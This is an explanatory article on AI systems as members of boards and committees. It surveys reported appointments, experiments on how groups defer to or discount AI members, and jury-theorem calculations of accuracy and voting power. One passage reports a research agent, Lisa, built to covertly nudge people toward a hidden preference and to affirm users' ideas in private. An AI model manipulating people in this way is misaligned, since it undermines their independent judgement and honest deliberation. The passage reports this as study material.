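# AI systems as members of human decision-making bodies

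## What a seat on a decision-making body consists of

An AI system is a member of a decision-making body, such as a board, committee or planning group, when the body has given it some of the rights of a human member. Members of these bodies read the same papers, discuss them and decide under a common rule, usually a majority vote. The first widely reported appointment of an AI system was in 2014. Most real cases are still on company boards, but the same questions arise in any group that decides together.

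International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi investment group and the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, first used an AI system called Aiden Insight at a board meeting on 6 May 2024. According to the company's account in Aletihad's *IHC’s Aiden Insight sets new benchmark for integration of AI* (2024), the software analysed decades of business data, broke down the group's performance figures and revenue streams, recommended ways to raise revenue, and produced a plan for cutting costs. The directors still made the decisions, because IHC (2024) had created the post that February for a non-voting observer. The account is promotional and doesn't identify any decision that the software changed, but it does show a board granting some of a director's rights and withholding others, including the vote.

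### The rights in a seat

A seat on a decision-making body is the set of rights a member holds, which may include receiving papers, attending, speaking, proposing, voting, blocking and breaking ties. A human director normally gets the first five together, so they seldom need listing, but an AI system can hold any one of these rights without the others.

Access to papers means receiving the reports, forecasts and draft agreements that go out before a meeting, many of them confidential. Attendance lets a member also hear what people say in the room but leave out of the minutes. A member with the right to speak may be able to speak unasked, or only when the chair asks for a view. The right to propose lets a member put a motion that the body then has to deal with, which is more than recommending something (Aiden's cost plan presumably needed a director to take it up). A vote counts towards the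 result. A veto, or right to block, defeats a motion however many members favour it. A casting vote settles a tie and usually belongs to the chair.

Much of the argument about AI members uses a coarser division between voice, the right to be heard before a decision, and vote, the right to have one's choice counted in it.

The roles that organisations have given AI systems, or have talked of giving them, run from tool to sole decider. Typically they carry these rights:

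| Role | Papers | Attend | Speak | Propose | Vote | Block or break ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Whatever its user supplies | No | To its user only | No | No | No |
| Observer | Yes | Yes | By invitation | No | No | No |
| Adviser | Yes | Often | Yes | Recommends, cannot move a motion | No | No |
| Voting member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only under a special rule |
| Sole decider | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Decides alone | Not needed |

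Organisations use the titles loosely. IHC calls Aiden an observer, but Aiden came with a cost-cutting plan for the company, which human observers do not usually do, and its rights look more like an adviser's. The governance consultant Kole, in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, placed the few existing AI board members in a grey zone between a supporting tool and a full voting member.

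An AI tool's output can enter a board's discussion even if the tool has no seat and no rights. National Law Review's *The Board Director's Playbook* describes a hypothetical director, Sam, who is on his way to a meeting about an unannounced acquisition. He types the details into his personal ChatGPT account and gets back a confident analysis that misses an important concern about the target. He then quotes its reassuring conclusion to the board without disclosing its source.

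Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. An AI system without a vote gains real authority when the members defer to it, meaning that they adopt its position because the AI holds it, without making an independent judgement. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, a job that usually falls to the chair. If the directors simply go with the AI's answer, the effect is the same as if it had a casting vote.

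### Who decides what, and how many AIs there are

A body that wants more than advice from AI has to choose how to divide authority. It also has to choose how many AI systems to have and whom they serve. People often treat the two choices as one. Under shared authority, people and AI make each decision jointly, under a common decision rule. Under distributed authority, people and AI systems make different decisions, or handle different steps of the same decision. A common AI is one system that serves or sits with the whole group (the centralised arrangement). Individual agents are separate systems that each advise or represent one member (the decentralised arrangement). Either way of dividing authority can be combined with either arrangement.

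Suppose three neighbours planning a street festival have to settle its date, budget and volunteer rota. If one AI system joins them and votes on all three matters, they share authority with a common AI. A majority is then three of four votes, so two neighbours who agree can no longer pass a motion by themselves. If each neighbour instead brings their own AI and every AI votes, the neighbours share authority with individual agents. A majority is then four of six votes, so even three unanimous neighbours need the support of at least one AI.

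The neighbours could instead decide the date and the budget themselves and leave the rota to AI. Authority is then distributed, whether they share one system or each have their own. If a single system draws up the rota for everybody, the AI is common. If each neighbour has an agent with a list of that neighbour's free evenings, and the three agents bargain until they agree on a rota, the AIs are individual agents. A single decision can also be divided, as when software shortlists three dates and the neighbours pick one.

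The number of systems also affects who controls them. The operator of an AI system is the person or organisation that configures it, supplies its information and can change or remove it. If the three neighbours share one AI, they need an operator they can all accept, whereas with individual agents each neighbour may operate their own. However, if all three agents run on the same underlying model, they may well make correlated errors, which are mistakes that several deciders tend to make on the same cases. Their votes then add less information than three independent votes would.

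If an AI can join the discussion but has no part in the decision, people keep all the formal authority. Most of the AI appointments that organisations have announced are of this kind, and most of the announced systems are common AIs, which serve a whole board or meeting.

### Appointments from 2014 to 2026

The earliest of them is also the most disputed. VITAL, short for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences, was a program that assessed biotechnology companies from data on their financing, clinical trials and intellectual property. On 13 May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund that had licensed the program eight days earlier, announced that it had appointed VITAL to its board. In *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), the firm said its partners gave the software "an equal vote on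 investment decisions". They meant this to signal the long-term goal of a program that could allocate a portfolio on its own.

Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* described the algorithm, VITAL, as the board's sixth member, with a vote like the others. It also quoted the firm's Charles Groome, who conceded that VITAL was not yet what one would call AI. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the senior partner, then clarified that no computer would sit at the boardroom table but that VITAL would still have an equal vote. The lawyer Goyal reported this in *Hong Kong VC firm appoints AI to Board of Directors* and objected that a vote alone does not make a board member, since directors also have duties to oversee the firm.

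Kaminskiy described a different arrangement in a 2017 interview that appears in Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. He said the firm treated VITAL as "a member of our board with observer status", and that the board had agreed to make no positive investment decision without the program's corroboration. Later writers disagree about which version is correct. Kole writes that VITAL was a non-voting member because Hong Kong company law did not permit anything more. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) says it earned actual voting rights, but cites the 2017 interview, in which Kaminskiy called it an observer. Probably the partners counted the program's output as a vote in their own deliberations, at least at first, and it never held a director's vote in law. None of these accounts gives the tally of an actual vote.

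VITAL had, if anything, more power as an observer than it would have had as a voting member. With six equal votes and a simple majority, four human members could have outvoted the program. Under the rule Kaminskiy described in 2017, the five human members could not invest without its agreement, even if they were unanimous, though they could still reject investments it favoured. Kole calls this a "veto-like power". Kaminskiy believed that without VITAL the fund would have gone under by investing in overhyped projects, but the only evidence for this is his own statement.

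Salesforce, the American business-software company, gave its Einstein software a place at a staff meeting, not on its board. Meyer's *An AI Bot Named Einstein Critiques Salesforce Execs Every Week* (2018) reports that the chief executive, Marc Benioff, told an audience at Davos in January 2018 that Einstein had occupied a seat at his senior Monday meeting for the past year. According to IBTimes UK, he described the seat to that audience as "kind of an empty chair". In Business Insider's *How Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff uses artificial intelligence to end internal politics*, Benioff describes 20 or 30 executives going through regions and products before he asks the software what it thinks. Einstein once forecast that a European executive would miss their target and gave the reasons. Benioff mentioned no vote. Any influence Einstein had depended on Benioff, who chose when to consult it and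 was also advertising a product.

The AI systems appointed in 2024 received titles on the board itself. IHC let Aiden, which the Emirati technology company G42 developed with Microsoft, attend board meetings and take part in the discussion. Aiden's remit covers risk assessment, strategic planning support and compliance monitoring. On 30 May the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales (REINSW), an Australian industry body, appointed a chatbot named Alice Ing as an adviser to its board. According to REINSW (2024), the bot runs within ChatGPT, and its tasks include pointing out where a decision may conflict with the institute's mission or code of ethics. That task would be hard to do without speaking unasked. In API Magazine's *Step aside humans*, the institute's chief executive, Tim McKibbin, said that Alice would attend all board meetings on screen and converse with the people in the room.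 REINSW's board page lists the bot under a separate heading from the directors.

Lloyds Banking Group went less far. In April 2026 the British bank became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Quinn reports in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* that the agent has access to confidential board material and that executives use it mainly to prepare for meetings. Lloyds told Retail Banker International that it was trialling AI tools for faster analysis and a broader range of perspectives. The supplier, Board Intelligence, also presents the system as a way for directors to prepare for meetings. The agent therefore has access to the board's papers but does not take part in its meetings. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, can imagine a later version that interrupts a meeting to disagree,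 but she called giving AI a formal legal vote a "dangerous leap".

### How common votes and other uses are

As of late 2026, few boards have given an AI system a seat and a vote. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knew of boards that had done so, but that it remained "very uncommon". The case on public record is SKAI, to which Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave voting rights in 2025. One obvious reason for the rarity is that, as Bana and Julka point out, most jurisdictions require a director to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity.

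Using AI without giving it a seat is far more common. *Boardroom AI use is rising faster than board oversight* (Schindlinger, 2026) reported that 82% of 104 directors of American public companies had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. OnBoard (2026) surveyed 531 governance professionals, and the figure among the directors was 92%. Schindlinger's employer, Diligent, and OnBoard both sell software to boards, so these numbers may be too high.

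Most companies have not arranged for any of this. *Deloitte Survey Tracks Corporate Boards' Use of AI* (Mutual Fund Directors Forum, 2026) reports Deloitte's survey of respondents from 92 public and 14 private companies. At public companies, 47% said that their company did not expressly support AI in board and committee work, 25% said that it permitted AI but provided no standard tools, and 8% had company-approved tools. About half of the public-company respondents (51%) and 73% of the private-company ones had no AI policy specific to the board. Respondents were generally unsure whether their boards used AI. On these figures, the usual AI in a boardroom is Sam's kind, an assistant that one director consults and that the rest of the board may not know about.

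Many boards are asking which decisions they should keep. Board Intelligence (2026) surveyed more than 400 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs at companies with a turnover above £50 million in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. Birchall reports that 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make. According to the firm's own announcement, 84% of boards are "debating" which decisions should be human-led and which AI-led. The two figures presumably come from differently worded questions. It is easier to claim a debate than an active review, so 49% is the safer estimate of how many boards have started this work.

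## How an AI member affects a group's discussion

Most AI systems that have joined boards can speak but not vote, so they can change a decision only by changing what the human members think or say.

An AI member affects the outcome of a discussion only if several things happen. It has to get a chance to speak and add something the members did not already have, such as a fact, an objection or an option. At least one member has to take this up, and the group then has to reach a decision it would not have reached without the AI.

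The last condition is the hardest to check. Suppose two of three neighbours planning a street festival already prefer June, their AI recommends June, and the group picks June. The AI may have had no effect, or the third neighbour may have been about to argue for July and kept quiet because the AI agreed with the others. In that case, the AI changed the discussion but possibly not the date. Only a comparison with similar groups that decide without an AI can distinguish these cases, and most experiments so far lack one.

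Members may also react to the source of a view and ignore its content, either by deferring to the AI or by discounting its view, which means giving the view less weight because an AI holds it. A member who checks the AI's reasoning and then accepts it, or rejects it because of a mistake, is doing neither. Counting how often members agree with an AI therefore doesn't measure deference, since good arguments also produce agreement.

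### When the AI speaks and who hears it

For *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a voice agent called Lisa on OpenAI's GPT-4o and put it into video calls with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. The pairs played consultants to a fictional high school and spent 12 to 15 minutes discussing each of three topics: the school's signature pizzas, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. The researchers gave every participant a starting preference. They also gave Lisa one, without telling the pairs, and designed the agent to nudge people subtly towards it.

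Each pair used three arrangements, one per topic. In the first, Lisa appeared at the table beside the two people. It could speak after three seconds of silence or raise a virtual hand with an audible ping. In the second, Lisa appeared smaller, at the edge of the screen. It could hear the discussion but could only raise its hand until someone invited it in. In the third, Lisa was absent from the shared room and could not hear the discussion there. Each participant had a private room in which to consult it.

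People used ordinary manners to manage Lisa, the AI agent. They told it to wait but rarely ignored it completely, and they often asked it to speak when the conversation slowed. Pairs who already agreed still asked Lisa for confirmation, which gave it another chance to push its own preference. People disagreed with it openly, but several admitted that they had been more polite than they would have been alone because their partner was watching.

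The button for inviting Lisa, the AI agent, in from the edge gave people less control than one might expect. Most pairs let it in earlier than they had planned, often because they were curious about its raised hand. They then left it at the table for the rest of the discussion, even when it visibly frustrated them, because removing it took another click and sometimes a negotiation with their partner.

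People treated Lisa as a tool in the private rooms. They went in with a specific question, left if they disliked the answer, and reported back whatever suited them. Some asked Lisa for arguments against their partner. People were also less critical of Lisa there, because its replies usually began by affirming their idea. One participant proposed a Japanese tea ceremony for the citizenship course, and Lisa suggested linking it to trade routes and resources. The pair had earlier agreed on cultural experiences, but the rest of their conversation was about trade. The partner had heard only a summary, so nobody else could notice Lisa's influence.

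Boards should probably worry most about this third arrangement, because directors who use AI mostly consult it alone already.

Johnson and colleagues have stronger evidence about how people talked than about what they decided. Participants' ratings of how much the agent, Lisa, influenced the final decision did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. No pair held a discussion without Lisa, and nothing was at stake. The arrangements also differed in several respects, so the results can't show whether Lisa's position on the screen, the invitation button or the privacy caused the differences in how people talked.

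In an experiment published by Harvard Business Review (2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then either talked to peers or used ChatGPT before forecasting again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Proposed explanations include people's tendency to trust an authority and ChatGPT's reliance on past trends. But the experiment covered only one share over one period, and the optimists might have looked better if the price had gone up more. It also didn't put an AI into a group, so it doesn't show whether colleagues would have corrected the ChatGPT users' forecasts at a meeting.

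### What the AI adds

*When AI Gets a Board Seat* (Stadler and Reeves, 2025) is the closest study of a real executive team. Starting in October 2023, Stadler and Reeves joined meetings for about a year at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with $85 million in revenue. During that period, the firm closed its Austrian factory, outsourced all production, sold a sewing plant in Slovakia and entered the American market.

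The two researchers used ChatGPT for the meetings in three ways. They gave it the agenda beforehand and shared its suggestions as each item came up. During the meetings, they wrote prompts in response to what the executives were saying. When the underuse of the production line came up, for example, they asked for other products the firm could make from the same material, and ChatGPT's list included woollen blankets, which the executives had already thought of. After meetings, the researchers used it to answer the team's open questions. They tried at least two versions of each method and afterwards interviewed the two brothers who run the firm.

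When the researchers entered only the agenda or the executives' questions, the brothers found the AI's output commonplace. It became useful when a human adviser, who had experience in strategy but no special knowledge of the firm, guided the exchange. Much of what the brothers valued may therefore have come from the adviser.

The executives valued the interruptions most. The pauses made them stop and think, most obviously about the factory, which had stood at the company's headquarters for more than 50 years. Stadler and Reeves had expected the delay and awkwardness to annoy people who had worked together for decades. If this is right, some of the benefit had little to do with the quality of ChatGPT's answers. A human outsider who kept asking the team to slow down might have had a similar effect, but the study didn't test this.

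ChatGPT's long lists also made the executives less careful, because they came to rely on the lists to catch anything they might have missed. Before one announcement, ChatGPT listed many factors to consider but left out the possible legal implications, and none of the executives raised them either. They found a solution afterwards. Stadler and Reeves call this a "completeness illusion". It is a less familiar form of deference than believing a false statement, since everything on the list may have been correct and the executives' mistake was to treat it as complete.

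This evidence comes from one family firm, and the main measure of success was the opinion of its two owners. Reeves also chairs a consulting firm's research institute, and a finding that AI needs an experienced strategic adviser beside it serves consultants' interests.

An AI can also serve as a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the majority whatever their own opinion, so that the group has to defend its choice. In their review of earlier work, Johnson and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues tested a language-model agent in this role, and that challenging the majority reduced groupthink and improved the groups' decisions. In Johnson and colleagues' own experiment, however, pairs who had already agreed were quick to ignore Lisa's objections at the table. One participant summed up the attitude as "well, who cares?" An AI devil's advocate probably has to speak before the members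 settle on an answer, or the chair has to require a reply to its objections.

### The comparison of human boards with an all-AI board

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) makes some of the strongest claims for AI in the boardroom, based on a different kind of experiment. Researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton compared six boards of human executives with one board made up entirely of AI chatbots.

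According to Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, all seven boards had the same agenda and discussed the same business issue, and the human directors assessed themselves after a two-hour meeting. Independent human experts and AI assessors then rated every board on eight criteria:

- decision quality
- how practical the decision was to implement
- collective learning
- participation by directors
- use of facts
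- fairness and inclusiveness of the process
- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

The AI board scored higher on almost everything. Both sets of assessors said that the human boards kept going over the options without settling on a clear strategy. The human boards also made little use of the papers they had received, whereas the chatbots cited figures from the papers and reconciled discrepancies during the discussion. However, the assessors found the AI board weak on the informal and interpersonal side of governance. INSEAD's abstract of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones* mentions trust-building and empathy.

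None of the seven boards had both people and AI systems as members, so the experiment did not test what happens when an AI joins a human discussion. When a chatbot cites the right figure, human directors who have skimmed the papers and already made up their minds may respond differently from other chatbots that have processed every page.

The result also calls for caution because the study covered only one AI board and one business case, and the assessors judged how the boards deliberated, since nobody carried out the decisions. Some of the criteria favour articulate, well-organised text, which language models produce easily. AI assessors might be biased towards such text, although the human experts largely agreed with them. The safest conclusion is that the AI board prepared and argued in a more orderly way than six groups of busy executives.

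Yakubovich and colleagues conclude that AI boards won't replace human ones, and recommend using them to rehearse discussions and test options. Shekshnia told Stern that an AI could summarise the papers, work out alternative scenarios or take part almost as a member, with its own voice. It could also coach the discussion, for instance by telling the chair that one director has talked for too long or that everybody has missed a good point. Members might accept a coach more easily because it would comment on the process and leave the substance to the directors, but this hasn't been tested.

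### Would the group have decided the same without the AI?

The experiment that came closest to making an AI a full member of a group is now mostly of historical interest. In *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), 20 English teachers in China ranked three student essays in committees of two teachers and an AI called AESER, which had the same right to speak and vote as they did. A trained model scored the essays and picked out the sentences that supported its scores. A hidden researcher decided when AESER spoke and which prepared template it used, but the teachers believed AESER was fully automatic.

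The committees followed the nominal group technique, a procedure meant to give every member an equal say. Members first read and ranked the essays in silence. Each then presented their ranking, and the group discussed the differences for up to 15 minutes. Members then voted separately, and the majority decided each place in the group's ranking. AESER asked a question whenever the group had been silent for about five seconds.

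Nine of the ten committees ended with the ranking AESER had presented at the start. Seven of the eleven teachers who had initially disagreed with that ranking switched to it, which looks like strong deference.

However, Zheng and colleagues' counts allow another reading. In seven committees, one teacher's silent ranking matched AESER's and the other's did not. The other four teachers who disagreed with AESER must have been paired with each other in two committees, which leaves one committee in which both teachers agreed with AESER from the start. AESER's ranking therefore had a majority in eight of the ten committees before discussion began, and would have won in those eight even if nobody had changed their mind. The discussion could have changed the result only in the two committees where both teachers initially disagreed with AESER. In one, the teachers adopted AESER's ranking, and in the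 other, AESER changed its vote at their suggestion.

In five of the seven split committees, the dissenting teacher switched to the ranking that AESER and the other teacher shared, and in the other two the dissenter moved closer to it. Several dissenters said that their human colleague had persuaded them, and one complained that AESER had missed the relevant points. But another said that she still disagreed after hearing her colleague, and began to doubt herself only when she saw that the AI had given exactly the same ranking. People don't always know what changed their minds, so these accounts can't establish how much the AI influenced them. There were also no comparison committees without an AI, or with a third human in its place, so one can't tell how many of the dissenters would have given way anyway.

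AESER contributed little to the conversation. The teachers mostly talked to each other and found that the AI couldn't follow a developing argument or take their opinions into account. Still, 12 of the 20 appreciated its questions because answering them meant reconsidering their reasons. Eleven preferred to think of it as an assistant. Eight explicitly supported giving it an equal vote, and five strongly opposed this. The complaints about rigidity are dated, since a system like Lisa can respond to what people have just said, but the pressure that a second, agreeing voice put on the dissenters does not depend on the technology.

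### What changes when there are several AI members

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24 from none to three quarters. They recruited 127 people from Chinese universities for the whole project. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can process images, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

The task was a game with no right answer. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the players at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The people earned more money for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many of the players were AIs. Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity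 of the players' final sentences, adjusted for each player's habitual style.

| Share of agents | People and agents | Consensus | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.70 | Not applicable |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.73 | People |

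With a few agents, the group agreed slightly more and still described the figure as people do, using words like "rabbit" and "sit". When a third or half of the players were agents, the group failed to settle on a description. When three quarters were agents, the group agreed again, but it used the agents' wording, such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The six people in that group adopted this language but reported less agreement with the final description than people in the group with three agents did.

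The agents had influence because they started out alike and changed little. They shared a model, so their first sentences resembled each other far more than the people's did, and a player saw similar wording from one partner after another. The agents also adjusted less to their partners in the early rounds. To measure influence on vocabulary, Chen and colleagues scored each word that survived to the end by how much the agents had used it early on, compared with the people. When a third of the players were agents, this score was 60.7%. The measure corrects for the number of agents, so 50% would mean an equal contribution per head. The agents therefore contributed more than their share, but by less than comparing 60.7% with 33.3% would suggest.

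Chen and colleagues then changed the agents' instructions while keeping their share at a third. Agents told to keep their own wording reduced consensus by a further 9.6%. They also had much more influence on ideas. The researchers divided the agents' contribution to the ideas in the final descriptions by their contribution to the words, and this ratio rose from 0.60 to 1.30. Agents told to imitate their partners had no significant effect on consensus, and their ratio fell to 0.34. With a smaller, less consistent model, consensus went back up to 0.73, because the agents no longer influenced the group steadily in one direction and the people converged among themselves.

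The operator of an AI member could therefore make it more or less influential with one line of instructions. In this game, though, stubbornness also made the group less likely to agree on anything.

There is little reason to trust the exact percentages, because the number of participants in each condition implies that Chen and colleagues ran only one group per condition. The dip at a third could partly reflect one group that happened not to settle. Describing a shape is also unlike a board decision such as whether to close a factory. Board members have interests, can be wrong, and aren't paid simply for sounding like one another. The mechanism is more credible than the thresholds. Several AI members built on one model would probably start from similar positions on a board too, and their agreement could look like independent support.

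### The cost of being labelled an AI

People may also give an AI less than they would give a person who behaves in the same way. To isolate this effect, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, recruited people in the United States to play an online game in groups of three. Every player was human, but each saw the other two labelled as Human or AI, and none knew their own label. The analysis covered 2,234 players from 776 groups.

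The three players had to divide 12 points. Any two could make a deal by choosing the same division and holding it for ten seconds, and the deal could include the third player or leave them with nothing. The points lost value over time and were worth nothing after two minutes. Each group played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled Human. AI-labelled players were included in slightly fewer final deals (83.5%, against 88.2% for Human-labelled players), but 71% of the earnings gap came from smaller payoffs in deals that did include them. The difference was already present in the opening offers, where players who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "human" between 3.2 and 3.3 points on average and the "AI"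 between 2.4 and 2.6.

The gap also appeared in deals that all three players accepted. An organisation that checks only whether its AI member took part in a unanimous decision would miss the gap.

The penalty was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labelled Human as when two were labelled AI. Godazgar and colleagues also told some participants that the AI was an independent agent and others that it might be acting for a person. The researchers expected people to be more generous to an AI that represented somebody. The gap was £0.160 in one version and £0.148 in the other. This difference is too small to support the prediction, but the data don't rule out a modest effect.

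Because people made all the moves, the label must have caused the difference, but it is less clear why. Players may have thought an AI deserves less or expected it to accept less. They could communicate only through offers on a grid, so an AI-labelled player couldn't argue for a better share. Only 9.2% of participants said at the end that they had doubted the AI labels. About 31% of those who joined a group were left out of the analysis, mostly because they dropped out, and the researchers couldn't say whether dropping out varied with the label.

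In the tangram game, Chen and colleagues found a similar reluctance. They showed participants a sample of their past exchanges and asked them to guess whether the partner had been a person or an AI, and to rate how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. After adjusting for how similar the sentences were, they found that participants were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI. This is weaker evidence than the bargaining result because participants were guessing, and somebody who dislikes a sentence may conclude that an AI wrote it.

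### Why some groups follow an AI and others discount it

These results conflict less than they seem to. People may discount an AI mainly when it competes with them for something and follow it more readily when it offers information. In the bargaining game, every point the AI-labelled player got was one that another player couldn't have. In the essay committees, a teacher who accepted AESER's ranking gave up their own opinion but lost no money, and in the tangram game, people gained by matching their partner, whatever kind of partner it was. No experiment has yet varied only whether the AI competes or offers information. If this explanation is right, a board would be more receptive to an AI's forecast than to its claim on next year's budget.

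An AI also has more influence when other members agree with it. Most of the teachers who changed their ranking faced an AI and a colleague who agreed with each other. In the tangram game, people were more willing to adopt a sentence the closer it was to what the whole group was saying, which counteracted their reluctance to copy an AI. That reluctance reversed where agents made up three quarters of the players, though only six people were in that group. An AI that disagrees with everyone is easy to ignore, but it becomes hard to ignore once it agrees with another member, and a member who is already in a minority will find it hardest to ignore.

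Members' beliefs about what an AI knows can make them trust it more or less. AESER introduced itself as trained on about a thousand student essays, and half of the teachers said this made it more credible. One of them opposed giving it a vote because people's awe of data would already give it so much influence. Seven others doubted that a machine could judge content or style. Members' own convictions also affect how they respond to an AI. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, most of the direct disagreement with Lisa came from participants with strong preferences, and their partners then began to question the agent too.

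Experience with an AI doesn't always change how people treat it. The executives at Giesswein relied on ChatGPT more as they got used to its lists, whereas the penalty in the bargaining game changed little over ten rounds. The executives had seen the tool produce something useful, while the bargainers had learned only what offers their AI-labelled opponents made. Godazgar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the difference between human and AI partners shrank or vanished when the agents acted fairly or when the group shared cooperative norms. A group's attitude to its AI member therefore probably depends on the member's record, if people can see it.

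Finally, people can discount an AI's idea only if they know it came from an AI. When one of Johnson's participants returned from a private room with Lisa's idea, the partner heard it from a friend. When a director repeats a chatbot's conclusion without naming its source, colleagues give it the weight they would give the director's own view. Requiring members to disclose such sources would let the others question the AI's reasoning. It would also expose good arguments to the penalty that Godazgar and colleagues measured, so the chair would have to make sure members discuss the argument as well as its source.

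## What an AI vote does to accuracy and voting power

An AI member with a vote can change a decision without persuading anyone, because its vote counts toward the total. The vote affects how often the group is right and takes some voting power away from the other members. For a small group, one can calculate both effects exactly.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual starting point is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to an odd-numbered group that votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability p of choosing the correct option, and p is above one half. The members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the majority's probability of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

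Suppose a board has five members who are each right 70% of the time. Exactly three of them are right in 30.9% of decisions, exactly four in 36.0% and all five in 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The board is right more often than any one member because the others can outvote one or two people who are wrong.

The size of the majority also affects how likely the decision is to be right. If both options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, a 3–2 vote on this board is right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single member, because two votes on each side cancel out. A 4–1 vote is right 93% of the time and a unanimous one 99%.

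The theorem applies only if a correct answer exists, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. Nobody has to know the answer when the vote is held. For example, the question "Will this acquisition earn more than it costs?" has a correct answer even if the board only learns it in ten years.

Independence is harder to achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people's errors can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because they share evidence, training and working conditions. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the same false sales figure can still mislead all five directors. In a more realistic version of the theorem, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below 100% because adding voters can't correct misleading evidence. An AI member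 that reads only the board's own papers will share some of the directors' errors for the same reason. One that draws on other data might add more to the group's accuracy, even if it is no more accurate by itself.

### Replacing one person with a better AI

Suppose the board replaces one of its five people with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The majority is then right in 89.0% of decisions, which is 5.3 percentage points better than the all-human board but 1.0 point worse than the AI deciding alone. In 82.5% of decisions, the AI and at least two people are right. In the other 6.5%, the AI is wrong but at least three people outvote it.

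Giving everyone an equal vote is a problem when members differ in ability. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for members who differ in this way but share a goal, such as three department heads who run a firm together. If errors are independent, the two options are equally likely to be correct, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each vote should be weighted by log(p/(1−p)), where p is the member's probability of being right.

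Each vote's weight is the logarithm of its odds because independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying their odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The AI's vote has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. Each person's vote has odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, and a weight of 0.85. If the AI favours a merger and three of the four people oppose it, the one supporter cancels one opponent. The remaining two opponents have combined odds of about 5.4 to 1, less than the AI's 9 to 1, so the board should follow the AI. If all four people oppose the merger, their combined odds are almost 30 to 1, so the board should follow them.

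With these weights, the group is right 91.7% of the time, and the people overrule the AI only when all four oppose it. That happens in about 3% of decisions, and the people are right in 77% of those. These cases account for the board's entire gain in accuracy over the AI alone.

### Why a board can't easily know p

The formula requires a number for each member. Berend and Sapir, in *The range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call the assumption that these numbers are known "very restrictive and often far from being fulfilled".

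A board makes few important decisions, they differ from each other, and the results arrive late or never. If it rejects an acquisition, it won't learn how the acquisition would have gone. Even when the outcomes are clear, a director's record gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a director voted on 20 comparable questions, all of which later had clear answers, and was right on 14, the 95% confidence interval for that director's accuracy would run from about 48% to 85%. At the bottom of this range, the director's vote should have a slightly negative weight, meaning that the board should count it for the opposite side. At the top, the weight should be twice what 70% accuracy would justify.

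Even thousands of test questions may not show how accurately an AI will vote. Its average score on a benchmark can differ from its accuracy on the question in front of the board, and the operator may update the system between meetings, so earlier results may not apply.

Giving the AI the wrong weight can make the group much less accurate. Suppose the board treats the AI as right 90% of the time when it is really right 60% of the time. With the weights above, the group is right 69.1% of the time, compared with 81.0% with equal votes. The extra weight therefore loses 11.9 points, whereas it gains 2.7 points if the AI is as good as the board thinks. If these are the only two possibilities, the board should be at least 82% sure that the AI is right 90% of the time before it departs from equal votes, and few boards could be that sure about a system they have used for a year.

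### What copying does

All of these figures assume that the people make up their own minds. Suppose instead that some of the four simply copy the AI's vote, while everybody still has one vote each:

| People who copy the AI | Group's accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | Group's accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.0% |
| One | 91.0% | 72.1% |
| Two | 90.0% | 60.0% |

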